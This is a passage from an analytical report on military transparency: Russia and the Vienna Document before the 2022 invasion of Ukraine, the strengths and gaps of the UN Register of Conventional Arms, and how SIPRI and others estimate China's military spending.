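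NATO members accused Russia of using both gaps. Davis reports that they claimed Russia frequently recast large exercises as a mixture of regular and snap ones, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. Other governments that suspected this could learn very little from a declared figure of 12,000, even when it was true.

Russia had its own complaints about NATO exercises near Russian borders and gaps in the document, and would not agree to modernise the text unless NATO changed its behaviour. States were supposed to reissue the document every five years but have not done so since 2011, though they have agreed on four additions, including one on announcing some exercises below the thresholds. Not all Russian specialists dismissed the document; PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, called it one of the few existing means of military cooperation in Europe.

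The most serious case was Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise that Russia and Belarus held in Belarus from 10 to 20 February 2022. Presidents Putin and Lukashenko had agreed on it on 29 December, 43 days before it began, just early enough to give the normal notice. In January, Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Russian regions of Bryansk and Smolensk, which border Belarus. Russia refused, reportedly because of Covid-19. Latvia later said that the pandemic had not stopped Russia and Belarus from gathering very large numbers of troops.

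On 9 February the three Baltic states formally asked Belarus to explain the exercise. Belarus answered that the exercise was below the notification threshold. Fox News gave an estimate of 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus at the time, more than three times that threshold and more than twice the threshold for inviting observers.

Both figures could be true if Belarus counted only some of those troops as taking part. The European Union complained that Belarus would not give the size of either the exercise or unspecified "border security measures" near Ukraine, so Belarus could have counted some soldiers under those measures instead. But this should not have kept it below the thresholds, which also apply to concentrations of troops that are not exercising. The American delegation told the other states that it was "neither credible nor possible" for so many Russian forces to fall below the thresholds.

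### The request of February 2022

Under the Vienna Document, a state alarmed by another state's unusual and unscheduled military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the answer doesn't satisfy the state that asked, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all 57 members, which may recommend ways to calm the situation.

Ukraine had already tried the procedure in April 2021, during an earlier Russian build-up. Russia reportedly stayed away from the meeting, but it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions in May. Only OSCE governments may read the inspectors' report, so the public never learned what they found. Russia then pulled back part of its force but sent thousands of troops to the border again in November.

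On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activity near the border and in occupied Crimea. Two days later the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had "failed to respond", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. But according to a Russian account on the website Embassy Life, Moscow replied that it was not conducting any "unusual" activity. Canada and Germany also referred to a reply, which they called inadequate. Russia most likely sent an answer that contained no numbers, locations or dates.

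Russia refused to attend the first meeting, on 15 February, on the same grounds. Its delegation described the troop movements as "routine and scheduled military exercises", according to TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*. Forty-four states attended. According to the British account, the Russian delegation said the next day that it would never take part in the procedure.

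A meeting for all members took place on 18 February, again without Russia. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) contains their statements. Sweden made the best legal point, that the Vienna Document does not let a state decide for itself whether its activity is unusual. If another state is worried, the first has to answer in good faith. Without that rule, any government could end the procedure by denying there was anything to discuss.

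Russia gave no figures, so other states supplied their own. Ukraine counted between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops near its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks, about seven times the number that requires notice. The United States estimated 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, but its figure included the Russian National Guard, other internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. The two estimates used different counting rules, and a Russian declaration would have been the obvious way to reconcile them. On 24 February, Russia invaded from the north, east and south.

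### Whether the refusal was a warning

Russia's refusals under the Vienna Document were arguably informative, even if the document failed in exactly the situation for which states had designed it. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, Britain argued that the "only logical conclusion" from three months of refusals was that Russia's intentions were malign. Davis writes that the document as a whole helped draw attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack, and that early warning is the most such agreements can offer once a state has decided on war.

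Britain was right about Russia's intentions, but the refusal was weaker evidence of them than this suggests. A refusal is evidence of a coming attack only to the extent that a state planning to attack is more likely to refuse than a state merely applying pressure. Russia had reportedly stayed away in April 2021 too, and no invasion followed that spring. Latvia concluded from the same silence only that Russia wanted to put pressure on Ukraine and raise tensions in the region.

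Belarus's behaviour is an even bigger problem for the defenders. Belarus attended its meetings, and on 14 February it agreed with Ukraine that each would let the other observe its exercises. Lithuania told the other states that it valued this willingness to talk, according to the OSCE (2022). Ten days later, Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarusian territory. A government that judged its neighbours by their attendance would have been right to worry about Russia but wrong to feel somewhat better about the border with Belarus.

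The stronger warning came from evidence Russia did not control. Canada cited commercial and other openly available satellite images, which showed more battalions heading to Ukraine while Moscow was announcing withdrawals. The United States cited its own intelligence on Russian plans to stage a pretext for war.

The document added a standard that Russia had accepted. Ukraine had the right to ask its questions, and it could point to agreed thresholds without having to prove that Russia meant to invade. This helped unite other governments, but it gave them no way to make Russia answer.

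### The exchange without Russia

Russia stopped supplying its yearly data the following winter. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Russia's chief delegate, Konstantin Gavrilov, announced this in a letter of 16 January 2023 to the Bosnian chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, which oversees the exchange. Graef dates the decision to January 2022, but this is probably a mistake, since Azerbaijan chaired the forum early that year. Russia also suspended inspections and evaluation visits.

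Russia has continued to explain its refusals. In the spring of 2025 the forum's chair, Kaja Tael, wrote to Moscow three times about missing data for 2024, including its defence plans. Russia answered each letter. In a statement published by the OSCE (2025), it said it had done so "in keeping with the principle of openness" and maintained that it was "impossible" to meet its commitments in current circumstances. Britain had also asked Russia in 2025 about incidents in other countries' airspace, and was still waiting for answers when the UK government published *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*.

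SIPRI (2026) still lists the Vienna Document among the arms control agreements in force on 1 January 2026, though the same list also includes the CFE Treaty. SIPRI also finds that many states are increasingly unwilling to be open about their forces because they think it could help their adversaries.

There are proposals to revive the exchange. Graef (2025) recommends that the OSCE hold a series of talks on confidence-building and arms control, and suggests that it could reassess the rules on announcing and observing exercises. Russia also says it wants such talks, though by April 2026 it had been withholding its own data for more than three years. In a statement that month, its delegation complained that the modernisation of the Vienna Document and the exchange of military information were disappearing from the forum's work programme (OSCE, 2026).

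## The UN Register of Conventional Arms and voluntary reports by sellers and buyers

Once a year, the UN asks every member state which major weapons it bought from or sold to other countries, and publishes the answers it receives in the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Register has no inspectors and sets no limits. Russia withholds its Vienna Document data but still praises this looser, worldwide exchange. In October 2025, its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Register was a key mechanism for transparency, according to a transcript of the *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

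### A quick answer to Iraq

Governments had debated openness about arms sales at the UN since the late 1970s, but with little urgency until August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait with weapons it had bought legally from Western and Eastern suppliers. Wezeman (2003), in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, explains that diplomats considered a binding agreement but chose voluntary reports because these could start soonest. They expected to fill the gaps later.

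In December 1991 the General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L by 150 votes to none. Iraq and Cuba abstained, and China was among the states that did not vote. The resolution's stated aim was to prevent "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations of arms. States sent their first reports in 1993, covering deliveries made in 1992.

At first, it was unclear whether the public would ever see the replies to the UN Register. Wezeman, one of the first outsiders to read them, was allowed to take notes in 1993 but not to make photocopies. The UN decided to publish the data soon afterwards, but Wezeman never found out why.

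### What states report

The Register covers seven categories of weapon, with definitions partly modelled on the CFE Treaty's. Expert groups have reviewed them about every three years and lowered some of the thresholds.

| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Carries at least four infantrymen, or a weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher |
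| Large-calibre artillery | At least 75 mm (100 mm until 2003) |
| Combat aircraft | Includes armed drones |
| Attack helicopters | Includes uncrewed ones |
| Warships | At least 500 tonnes (750 until 2006), or smaller with missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 km |
| Missiles and launchers | Range of at least 25 km, plus portable anti-aircraft launchers since 2003 |

For each category, a state need only report the number of items and the other country in the deal. If it buys ten tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same seller, it can report 25 tanks. One "warship" could be a small landing ship or a 45,000-tonne aircraft carrier. Many states volunteer more detail. In its report for 2021, Malaysia named the model of six American attack helicopters but described 48 Norwegian missiles only as surface-to-surface. Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024), in *Transparency in Armaments in South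 East Asia*, concluded from other public sources that these were probably Naval Strike Missiles, long-range weapons that could matter to the regional balance.

Many African governments worry more about rifles than tanks, because a few thousand rifles are enough to start a war in a country with a weak army. In 2003, the General Assembly invited states to include small arms in their reports as background information. In 2016, an expert group proposed a trial of "seven plus one", in which states report small arms on a separate form alongside the Register's seven categories.

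The larger omission is weapons that never cross a border. States may report what they hold and what they buy from their own factories, but the UN treats this information as optional. A participating country must therefore report the tanks it imports but not the ones it builds, so importers have to disclose more than producers. Supporters of the Register expected to end this imbalance within a few years, but China, India and Israel opposed this in the 1990s. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* points out that the gap is growing, because more buyers now assemble foreign weapons at home under licence, and states do not report these as transfers.

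### One deal, two reports

The Register's only built-in check is that seller and buyer report the same deal separately. In 1998 South Africa reported exporting two Impala combat aircraft to Cameroon the year before, while Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa found its own mistake and sent the UN a correction, as Chalmers and Greene (1999) describe in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*. The check worked as it should because Cameroon also filed a report. Until then, South Africa was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that had ever reported a transfer.

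More often, both figures stay in the record. For 1998, South Korea reported importing 530 missile systems from the United States, which reported exporting 27 to South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fewer Countries Submit Arms Trade Data to UN Register*. Timing could explain part of the gap. Some governments count an export when the weapon leaves their territory and others when ownership passes, so the two sides may enter one shipment under different years. The American report for 1997, which Chalmers and Greene quote, lists a total of 344 missiles and launchers for South Korea. Even if South Korea had counted all of those in 1998, the total would be 371, leaving 159 unexplained. South Korea may have used a broader definition or included still older deliveries, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

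Other discrepancies come from odd ways of counting. Poland ranked second among the world's exporters for 1998 because it had entered 1,000 mortar rounds as artillery. Until 2002 the United States left out most weapons it had leased or lent, including most of the warships it transferred abroad, because it still owned them.

Chalmers and Greene found that buyers' and sellers' reports matched in only about 40 percent of cases, with no real improvement since the Register began. For American exports the figure was 24 percent. Twenty years later Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, compared the entries line by line:

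| | Exporters' entries | Importers' entries |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides roughly agree | 20 | 20 |
| The two sides disagree | 61 | 33 |
| No entry to compare with | 141 | 7 |
| Outside the Register's scope, or a mistake | 78 | 23 |
| Total | 300 | 83 |

A buyer's report therefore confirmed only one export entry in 15. Of the 81 export entries that had a counterpart, a quarter matched under a generous standard that accepted totals up to 25 percent apart.

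Chalmers and Greene thought the discrepancies rarely came from an intent to mislead, and the known causes support this view. But a false entry would be hard to spot among so many honest mismatches. The UN office that runs the Register may query an obvious slip, such as a weapon in the wrong category, but has no power to investigate. Matching reports don't prove accuracy either. Iran's early reports always matched those its suppliers had already submitted, but Iran often reported very late and could have copied the suppliers' figures.

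Two-sided reporting has been more useful for filling gaps when one side doesn't report than for catching errors. When China stopped reporting in 1998, Pakistan disclosed that it had imported eight missiles or launchers from China. Bangladesh disclosed imports of 232 Chinese tanks the following year. Exporters' reports also reveal imports that buyers leave out. For 2017, exporters named 86 countries as recipients, but only 33 of them submitted a report, and 15 of those said they had imported nothing. The method fails when neither side reports. Russia has never reported its exports to Algeria, although other official Russian sources mention them, and Algeria does not report either.

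### How many states take part

Participation peaked in 2001 and had fallen by more than half within 15 years.

| Year | Reports | Year refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 85–99 a year | Deliveries |
| 2001 | 126 | Deliveries |
| 2002–2006 | 113–123 a year | Deliveries |
| 2012 | 52 | Submission |
| 2016 | 45 | Deliveries |
| 2017 | 48 | Deliveries |
| 2023 | 74 | Submission |
| 2024 | 71 | Submission |
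| 2025 | 75 | Submission |

The figures up to 2006 are SIPRI's, those for 2016 and 2017 are Wezeman's, and the rest come from the UN. They are not perfectly comparable because some count reports by the year of the deliveries and others by the year the report arrived. Late reports also change the totals. The UN's disarmament yearbook gave 65 reports for 2024, but UNODA (2026) raised this to 71. For 2012, Global Issues' *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014) gives 72 instead of 52. Even the latest total, 75 reports, represents only 39 percent of UN members.

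Most of the states that dropped out had nothing to declare. According to an expert group's report to the United Nations (2016), 53 percent of the 113 reports in 2007 were "nil" returns, from states that had neither bought nor sold anything in the seven categories, compared with 25 percent of the 52 reports in 2012. Nil returns therefore fell from about 60 to 13, which accounts for roughly 47 of the 61 lost reports. The number of states reporting actual exports stayed at about 31 a year, but the number reporting actual imports fell from an average of 42 a year in 2008–2011 to 27 in 2012–2015, a more serious loss than the nil returns.

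A missing nil return still does some harm, because other governments cannot tell whether the state bought nothing or is hiding something. The UN now accepts a "rolling" nil return that stays valid for three years. This saves work for small states, but the return becomes a forecast rather than a record of what happened.

Officials and researchers have attributed the decline to several causes. Ministries are short of staff, people who know the form change jobs, and the foreign ministry may depend on customs or defence officials for the data. Malaysian, Philippine and Singaporean officials told Wezeman and colleagues that they had too little time between the UN's request in February and the 31 May deadline. They knew that importers are asked to report more than countries with their own arms industries, but said this did not affect whether they reported. South East Asian states were once among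 the most diligent reporters in the world, but only Singapore reported on deliveries from 2017 to 2020.

Overwork cannot fully explain why states fail to report. For 2017, 36 of Europe's 47 states reported, against one of 54 in Africa and one of 15 in the Middle East. Members of the Arab League have long objected that the Register leaves out weapons of mass destruction. Western governments refuse to add them, and this dispute blocked most other reforms during the Register's first decade. Wezeman doubted in 2003 that Saudi Arabia or Syria would report even if the Register covered these weapons. States can easily support the Register in principle without reporting to it. Of the 163 states that voted for it at least once in 2011 or 2013, 69 sent no report between 2011 and 2015.

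### What a legal duty changed

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is a fair comparison because it uses the same seven categories, plus small arms. Unlike the Register, it requires its members to report every year. By March 2019, 54 of the 89 states required to report for 2017 had done so, or 61 percent, compared with 25 percent for the Register.

The legal duty probably helped, but the comparison overstates the treaty's advantage. Its members chose to join, and several large exporters and importers have stayed out. Members may also restrict their reports to other members, whereas every report to the Register is public. Four states restricted their reports for 2017, and 19 of 69 did for 2022. This loss of openness partly offsets the treaty's gain in reporting.

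The treaty also provides evidence about why states neglect the Register. For 2017, 18 UN members reported to the treaty but not to the Register, although they had already gathered nearly the same data. Starting with their reports for 2021, treaty members have been able to tick a box that lets the UN reuse their figures. They now tick it on more than half of their reports, which probably explains part of the Register's recovery.

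### China and the Taiwan entries

China reported in each of the Register's first five years, though it complained that the requirements were almost too burdensome and might threaten its security. In 1996 the United States began to include its arms deliveries to Taiwan, and China protested. The next year the United States referred to "the Chinese province of Taiwan", but this did not satisfy China. In 1998 the American report listed 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles for the island in a footnote, and China sent no report that year.

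China's delegate, Li Changhe, argued that the Register was for transfers between sovereign states and that Taiwan, as a province of China, did not belong in it, according to the news bulletin SUNS (1998). The UN tried to stay out of the dispute by printing a notice that it took no position on the legal status of any territory.

Chalmers and Greene accepted China's explanation and recommended a compromise in which Washington would leave its Taiwan sales out of the Register, if China would not return otherwise, and report them to Congress and in smaller international exchanges. France was already omitting its sales to Taiwan, although by one estimate they made up 62 percent of French arms exports in 1997. In 2003, Wezeman was less sure that Taiwan was China's only reason for leaving.

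Events mostly supported Chalmers and Greene. The Arms Control Association later recounted that the United States agreed in the summer of 2006 to leave Taiwan out of its future reports. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011) that this had "satisfactorily resolved" the problem and that China had been reporting again since 2007. China still reported for 2017, by which time it was one of the world's five largest arms exporters.

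China was willing to publish figures on its own arms trade, but it would not belong to a register that seemed to treat Taiwan as a state. The settlement of this dispute left a substantial gap in the data, because the UN does not ask Taiwan to report and Taiwan's main supplier no longer reports its arms exports there. Taiwan was the world's largest arms importer in 1997 by SIPRI's estimate, and it is among the most likely places for a major war.

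### The 2025 revision and Russia's objection

The latest expert group completed its review in 2025 and recommended changes to what the Register covers. At the October meeting where Russia praised the Register, the Russian delegate was sceptical of attempts by "certain countries" to widen its scope. He complained that states had used it for purposes outside its remit, including to set the terms of arms embargoes. He presumably meant embargoes that use the Register's categories to define which weapons they ban. From Russia's point of view, any category added to the Register could also be added to sanctions.

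In resolution 80/28, adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly nevertheless changed the Register's scope as the experts had recommended and stressed the importance of reporting small arms under "seven plus one". States may still choose whether to report their holdings and domestic purchases, although the founding resolution treated this as temporary 34 years earlier.

### Whether it ever gave warning

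The Register has not given the early warning that governments wanted after Iraq invaded Kuwait, partly because it is too slow. A state that receives tanks in January need not report them until the end of May the following year, almost 17 months later.

Deliveries alone also cannot show a build-up. In the Register's early years, Greece reported importing 897 tanks and Turkey 966. Wezeman compared these figures with *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces. Between 1991 and 1996, the Greek tank fleet shrank from 1,879 to 1,735, while the Turkish fleet grew by about 500. Many of the imports had replaced older tanks, so the import figures alone could be mistaken for preparation for war between the two rivals. Entries also usually omit the age of the weapons. At least 85 of the 192 entries for 2001 concerned second-hand equipment, but only one was labelled as used.

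The UN estimates that the Register captures about 90 percent of the world's arms trade. That may be true, since nearly all the big exporters report. But most of this information was already public, and SIPRI and others were collecting much of it, often in more detail.

Even a complete register might not have helped with Iraq. Its suppliers knew what they had sold it during the 1980s, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had paid for some of the shipments because they saw Iraq as protection against Iran. Everyone could have agreed on how many tanks Iraq had and still considered them stabilising until it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN has never defined an "excessive and destabilizing" accumulation of arms, and it has no procedure for acting on a report that seems to show one.

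Chalmers and Greene, who defended the Register, credited it with more modest achievements. Governments could cite its figures in talks with their neighbours because those figures were official, and legislators could use them to question ministers. It also made governments find out what they were selling. Before 1993, several major exporters in the developed world had not compiled annual figures for their arms transfers.

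## SIPRI's estimate of Chinese military spending

China announces a defence budget every year, but few foreign analysts accept it as the full cost of the country's armed forces. SIPRI's estimate is the most widely used alternative, according to *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024), a study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

The Swedish parliament set up SIPRI in 1966 as an independent foundation, and the Swedish government still provides much of its funding. SIPRI works from open sources. For military spending, it looks first for official documents and governments' replies to questionnaires, then for publications that quote official data, such as NATO statistics, and only then for reports in specialist journals and newspapers. Outside experts also send it figures, usually for their own country, for a fee that is typically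 $150 to $500 a year.

SIPRI's definition of military spending covers the armed forces, the defence ministry, other agencies that work on defence projects, and military space activities. It also covers paramilitary forces that SIPRI judges to have military training and equipment. The total should include pay, pensions, operations, weapons, research, bases and military aid to other countries. It should exclude civil defence and the costs of past military activity, such as veterans' benefits and demobilization.

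Few national budgets match this definition, but SIPRI often has to use them anyway. It prioritizes keeping each country's definition the same from year to year, so it considers its data better for following one country over time than for closely comparing two countries. Beaver notes that American lawmakers often compare the US budget with those of rivals to argue for spending more or less.

### Building the estimate item by item

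SIPRI starts with China's official military budget and adds military spending that the government funds outside it. Shaoguang Wang devised the method for SIPRI in 1999, and *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) revised it.

| Spending outside the official budget | How SIPRI arrives at a figure |
|---|---|
| People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force | Published spending up to 2019, then growth in the public security budget |
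| Soldiers' demobilization and retirement payments | Published spending up to 2019, then growth in the defence budget |
| Extra military research and development | A share of central government spending on science and technology |
| Coast guard | Half its estimated cost in 2015, increased with the number of ships |
| Military construction | Growth in line with the economy after 2006; zero since 2023 |
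| Arms imports | Russian figures, or changes in SIPRI's own measure of arms transfers; zero since 2020 |
| The army's commercial earnings | A steadily shrinking sum after 1999; zero since 2015 |
| Subsidies to the arms industry | A share of all industrial subsidies; zero since 2010 |

In 2019 these additions came to 448 billion yuan, or 27 percent of SIPRI's total of 1,660 billion, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China’s military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021).

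Much of SIPRI's raw material is official. For its 2021 figure, SIPRI could cite Chinese finance ministry pages for the defence budget, the armed police and science spending. The central budget for the armed police is public (178.8 billion yuan in 2025), but analysts disagree about whether it belongs in the total. An article in The Asan Forum calls it "puzzling" that SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which publishes *The Military Balance*, both include this force of 660,000. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists the force's duties as internal security, law enforcement and maritime rights, but adds that China's Central Military Commission controls it directly.

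SIPRI's estimate for China includes demobilization payments to former soldiers along with their pensions, although its general definition of military spending excludes demobilization costs. The Chinese total is therefore somewhat larger than it would be under a strict reading of the definition.

China's coast guard has no published budget of its own. SIPRI counts half of its estimated 2015 spending, or 5.6 billion yuan, as military. The fleet grew by an average of 16 percent a year over the next four years, according to IISS ship counts. Five years of growth at that rate gives 5.6 × 1.16⁵, or 11.8 billion yuan, for 2020. Ship numbers are a crude guide to spending on fuel and pay, but doubling the 2020 figure would raise SIPRI's total by less than 1 percent.

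SIPRI set four items in its estimate to zero as China changed. The army gave up most of its businesses, arms companies became profitable, and SIPRI concluded that the defence budget now covered arms imports. The case for dropping subsidies is the least certain. IISS's *Military Expenditure* (2022) points out that audits of China's state-owned arms companies still show some government subsidies, although outsiders cannot tell how much of this money supports military work.

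### The hidden research budget

The weakest step in the estimate concerns military research that China does not disclose. SIPRI takes the central government's spending on science and technology, *S*, and subtracts the part that civilian agencies report, *D*. It assumes that the rest goes to agencies with military or security functions and that 90 percent of it is military:

extra military research = 0.9 × (*S* − *D*)

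*Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, repeated this calculation with budgets for 2021. Total science spending was 379 billion yuan, of which agencies disclosed 248 billion. Ninety percent of the remaining 131 billion is 118 billion. SIPRI's figure for 2019 was much higher, at about 170 billion. SIPRI had calculated the disclosed share from data for 2011–14 and applied it to later years, instead of subtracting each year's disclosed budgets.

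Neither calculation provides evidence for the 90 percent itself. Yerger and colleagues' list of silent agencies includes the space administration, the nuclear safety regulator and the Ministry of State Security, which could all be paying for research that has little to do with the armed forces. It also includes the Ministry of National Defense, whose research may already be in the official defence budget.

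SIPRI's rule is that its estimates are "never based on assumptions or extrapolations". Its estimate for China contains both, since the 90 percent is an assumption and the coast guard figure is an extrapolation. SIPRI admits that hidden research spending can currently only be estimated by "educated guesswork". The exception is still defensible, because leaving this spending out would amount to assuming that China has none.

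This guess also has a limited effect on SIPRI's total. If only half of the undisclosed money were military, the research item for 2019 would fall from 170 billion to about 94 billion yuan, and the total would fall by less than 5 percent. Leaving the item out entirely would lower the total by about 10 percent.

Research money from outside the central science budget could matter more. According to the IISS, local governments have spent more on research than the central government since 2012. The scholar Tai Ming Cheung also identified state investment funds and capital-market financing for defence and dual-use projects. Between 2013 and 2020 these sources were worth 27 percent of the official defence budget, ranging from 3 percent to more than 50 percent by year. Some of that money paid for civilian technology, but no public source shows how much.

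Yerger and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap by adding 105 billion yuan for universities and 40 billion for arms companies. This required more guesses, such as counting half of the research at 24 universities as military because an Australian database rated them a "very high" security risk. Their main evidence for this share was anecdotal, including a figure of 52 percent for the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2018. The Pentagon pays for 56 percent of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which gives their assumption some support, but its average share across 625 American institutions is 8 percent.

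### A lower figure in 2021

Tian and Su's revision, which SIPRI published in January 2021, reduced the estimate for 2019 by 142 billion yuan, to 1.66 trillion yuan ($240 billion). This lowered SIPRI's figure from 49 percent to 37 percent above the official budget of about 1.2 trillion yuan. The revision removed arms imports from the estimate and reduced the figure for military construction, but raised the figure for payments to former soldiers. SIPRI lowered its estimate while many American politicians were arguing that China spent far more than anyone thought, which is some evidence of SIPRI's independence.

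An older SIPRI commentary, written when the estimate was a little over 50 percent above the official budget, warned of a "substantial margin of error". Its author was also very sceptical of claims that China spent twice the official figure, because SIPRI's allowance for research was already so large that China's ratio of research to weapons purchases was one of the highest in the world.

SIPRI (2026) estimates China's military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP. That is 36 percent higher than China's official military budget for the year, which CSIS converts to about $246.5 billion. The United States spent $954 billion, 2.8 times as much as China. SIPRI prints the Chinese figure in square brackets to mark it as an estimate, but gives no range.

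### Rival estimates

The IISS estimate for 2025 is $341 billion, less than 2 percent above SIPRI's. The two were also close for 2019, at 1,640 and 1,660 billion yuan. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be, because both institutes started from Wang's work and rely on the same Chinese budget documents. The estimates also differ in coverage. The IISS said in 2022 that it leaves out military construction and payments to former soldiers, which SIPRI includes, so it must have higher figures for something else to reach a similar total.

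Other estimates differ much more. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) estimated $471 billion for 2024. The $700 billion figure became popular in Washington after Senator Dan Sullivan said in 2023 that an internal government document contained it. The table compares these figures with others for 2024. Its SIPRI figure is the one quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

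| Source | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China's official budget | 232 | Market exchange rate |
| IISS | 309 | Its ratio to the official budget for 2021, applied to 2024 |
| SIPRI | 318 | Wider coverage, market exchange rate |
| Pentagon | 306–378 | 32 to 63 percent above the official budget |
| Fravel and colleagues | 333 | Wider coverage, market exchange rate |
| Fravel and colleagues | 471 | Wider coverage, PPP |
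| Figure quoted by Senator Sullivan | 700 | No published method; quoted in 2023 |

The Pentagon's percentages come from its 2025 report, as cited by CSIS. A year earlier, the Pentagon estimated a range of $330 billion to $450 billion, and in 2002 it thought China might be spending up to four times its official budget. So the American government's published estimates have moved towards SIPRI's estimate, while the figure quoted in the Senate moved away from it.

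All the estimates at market exchange rates lie between $306 billion and $378 billion. Higher estimates depend largely on the method used to convert yuan into dollars.

### How the exchange rate adds $138 billion

SIPRI converts yuan at the market exchange rate, which was about 7.2 to the dollar in 2024. It acknowledges that this rate doesn't always reflect price differences between countries. A dollar's worth of yuan buys more of a soldier's time in China than a dollar buys in the United States. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by using a rate at which both currencies would buy the same goods.

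Fravel and colleagues used a different PPP rate for each part of the budget. Their appendix, *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), sets out the calculation for the official budget:

| | Billion yuan | Yuan per dollar at PPP | $ billion at PPP | $ billion at market rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 494.3 | 3.38 | 146.5 | 68.7 |
| Operations and training | 554.4 | 5.14 | 107.8 | 77.0 |
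| Equipment | 621.2 | 9.33 | 66.6 | 86.3 |
| Total | 1,670 | | 321 | 232 |

A budget's dollar value at PPP is its value in yuan divided by the PPP rate. The rate for personnel is the average of two others. The first compares military pay. A Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month and an American one about $2,730, which gives a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. The second is the World Bank's rate for household consumption, 4.05, which stands in for food and clothing. The rate for equipment comes from World Bank price surveys, which have consistently found that machinery costs more in China than the market exchange rate implies. China's equipment budget is therefore smaller in dollars at PPP than at the market exchange rate.

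Spending outside the official budget adds 726 billion yuan, which is worth $101 billion at the market rate or $150 billion at PPP. The final estimate of $471 billion is $239 billion higher than the official budget at the market rate, and the share of that difference due to wider coverage depends on the order of the adjustments. If one widens the coverage first, coverage adds $101 billion (42 percent of the difference) and PPP adds $138 billion. If one converts the official budget to PPP first, PPP adds $89 billion and coverage adds $150 billion (63 percent).

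Yerger and colleagues relied even more on PPP for their estimate of about $500 billion for 2020. Their total was 1,829 billion yuan, or $265 billion at the market rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar. They instead divided it by 3.67, an average of their rates for personnel (1.87), training and maintenance (4.18) and equipment (4.78). Nearly half of their estimate therefore comes from using PPP instead of the market rate.

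The main dispute is over equipment. Yerger and colleagues argue that local prices should apply because China develops and builds most of its weapons at home with cheap labour. Fravel and colleagues reply that advanced weapons depend on imported components and machine tools, or on expensive efforts to replace them. They concede that one could reasonably use the market rate for equipment, which would raise their total by about $20 billion. The World Bank's machinery rate covers goods such as engines, computers and motor vehicles, and may be a poor guide to the cost of a submarine. Neither side can settle the matter because China publishes no detailed prices for its weapons.

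PPP alone can hardly justify the $700 billion figure. Using the wide coverage of Fravel and colleagues, spending is 2,396 billion yuan, which converts to $573 billion at the World Bank's PPP rate for the whole economy, 4.18 yuan per dollar. Reaching $700 billion would take either another 530 billion yuan of hidden spending or a rate of about 3.4 for everything. Applying that rate to everything would assume that Chinese fighter aircraft are as cheap relative to American ones as Chinese soldiers are relative to American soldiers.

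What PPP means is debatable even for soldiers. In 2019 China had two million active personnel and the United States had 1.4 million, yet at market rates China budgeted $71 billion for personnel and the United States $157 billion. The economist Peter Robertson argued at an IISS workshop in 2022 that this gap mostly reflects higher wages throughout the American economy. Fravel and colleagues think the higher pay also buys longer-serving and more capable soldiers. Both are probably partly right. This makes PPP hard to apply, because it should compare identical goods and American and Chinese sergeants are not identical.

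Robertson's earlier work also shows how much the result can depend on one rate. In 2019 he put the PPP rate for Chinese military labour at 1.2 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, each yuan of pay is worth more than twice as many dollars as it is at the rate of 2.7 derived from actual salaries. He later lowered his estimates, but Fravel and colleagues note that the revisions received less attention than the original.

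A larger Chinese total also narrows the gap with the United States less than the headlines suggest. Fravel and colleagues counted similar items for both countries, including $369 billion for American veterans, and reached an American total of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. By that measure, the United States spent 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as China in 2024, compared with 3.2 times by SIPRI's estimates.

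The Lowy Institute took the updated version of this estimate, $474 billion, added 7 percent a year, and projected that China would spend $998 billion in 2035. The projection assumes that China's price advantage will last. In 2005, the World Bank surveys found that the yuan bought 2.4 times as much as the market exchange rate implied, but by 2017 it bought only 1.6 times as much.

### The CIA's revision of Soviet spending

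A much larger revision in 1976 shows how wrong such estimates can be. The CIA told Congress that the Soviet Union had spent 50 to 55 billion roubles on defence in 1975, about twice its earlier estimate. Its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy rose from about 6 percent to between 11 and 13 percent.

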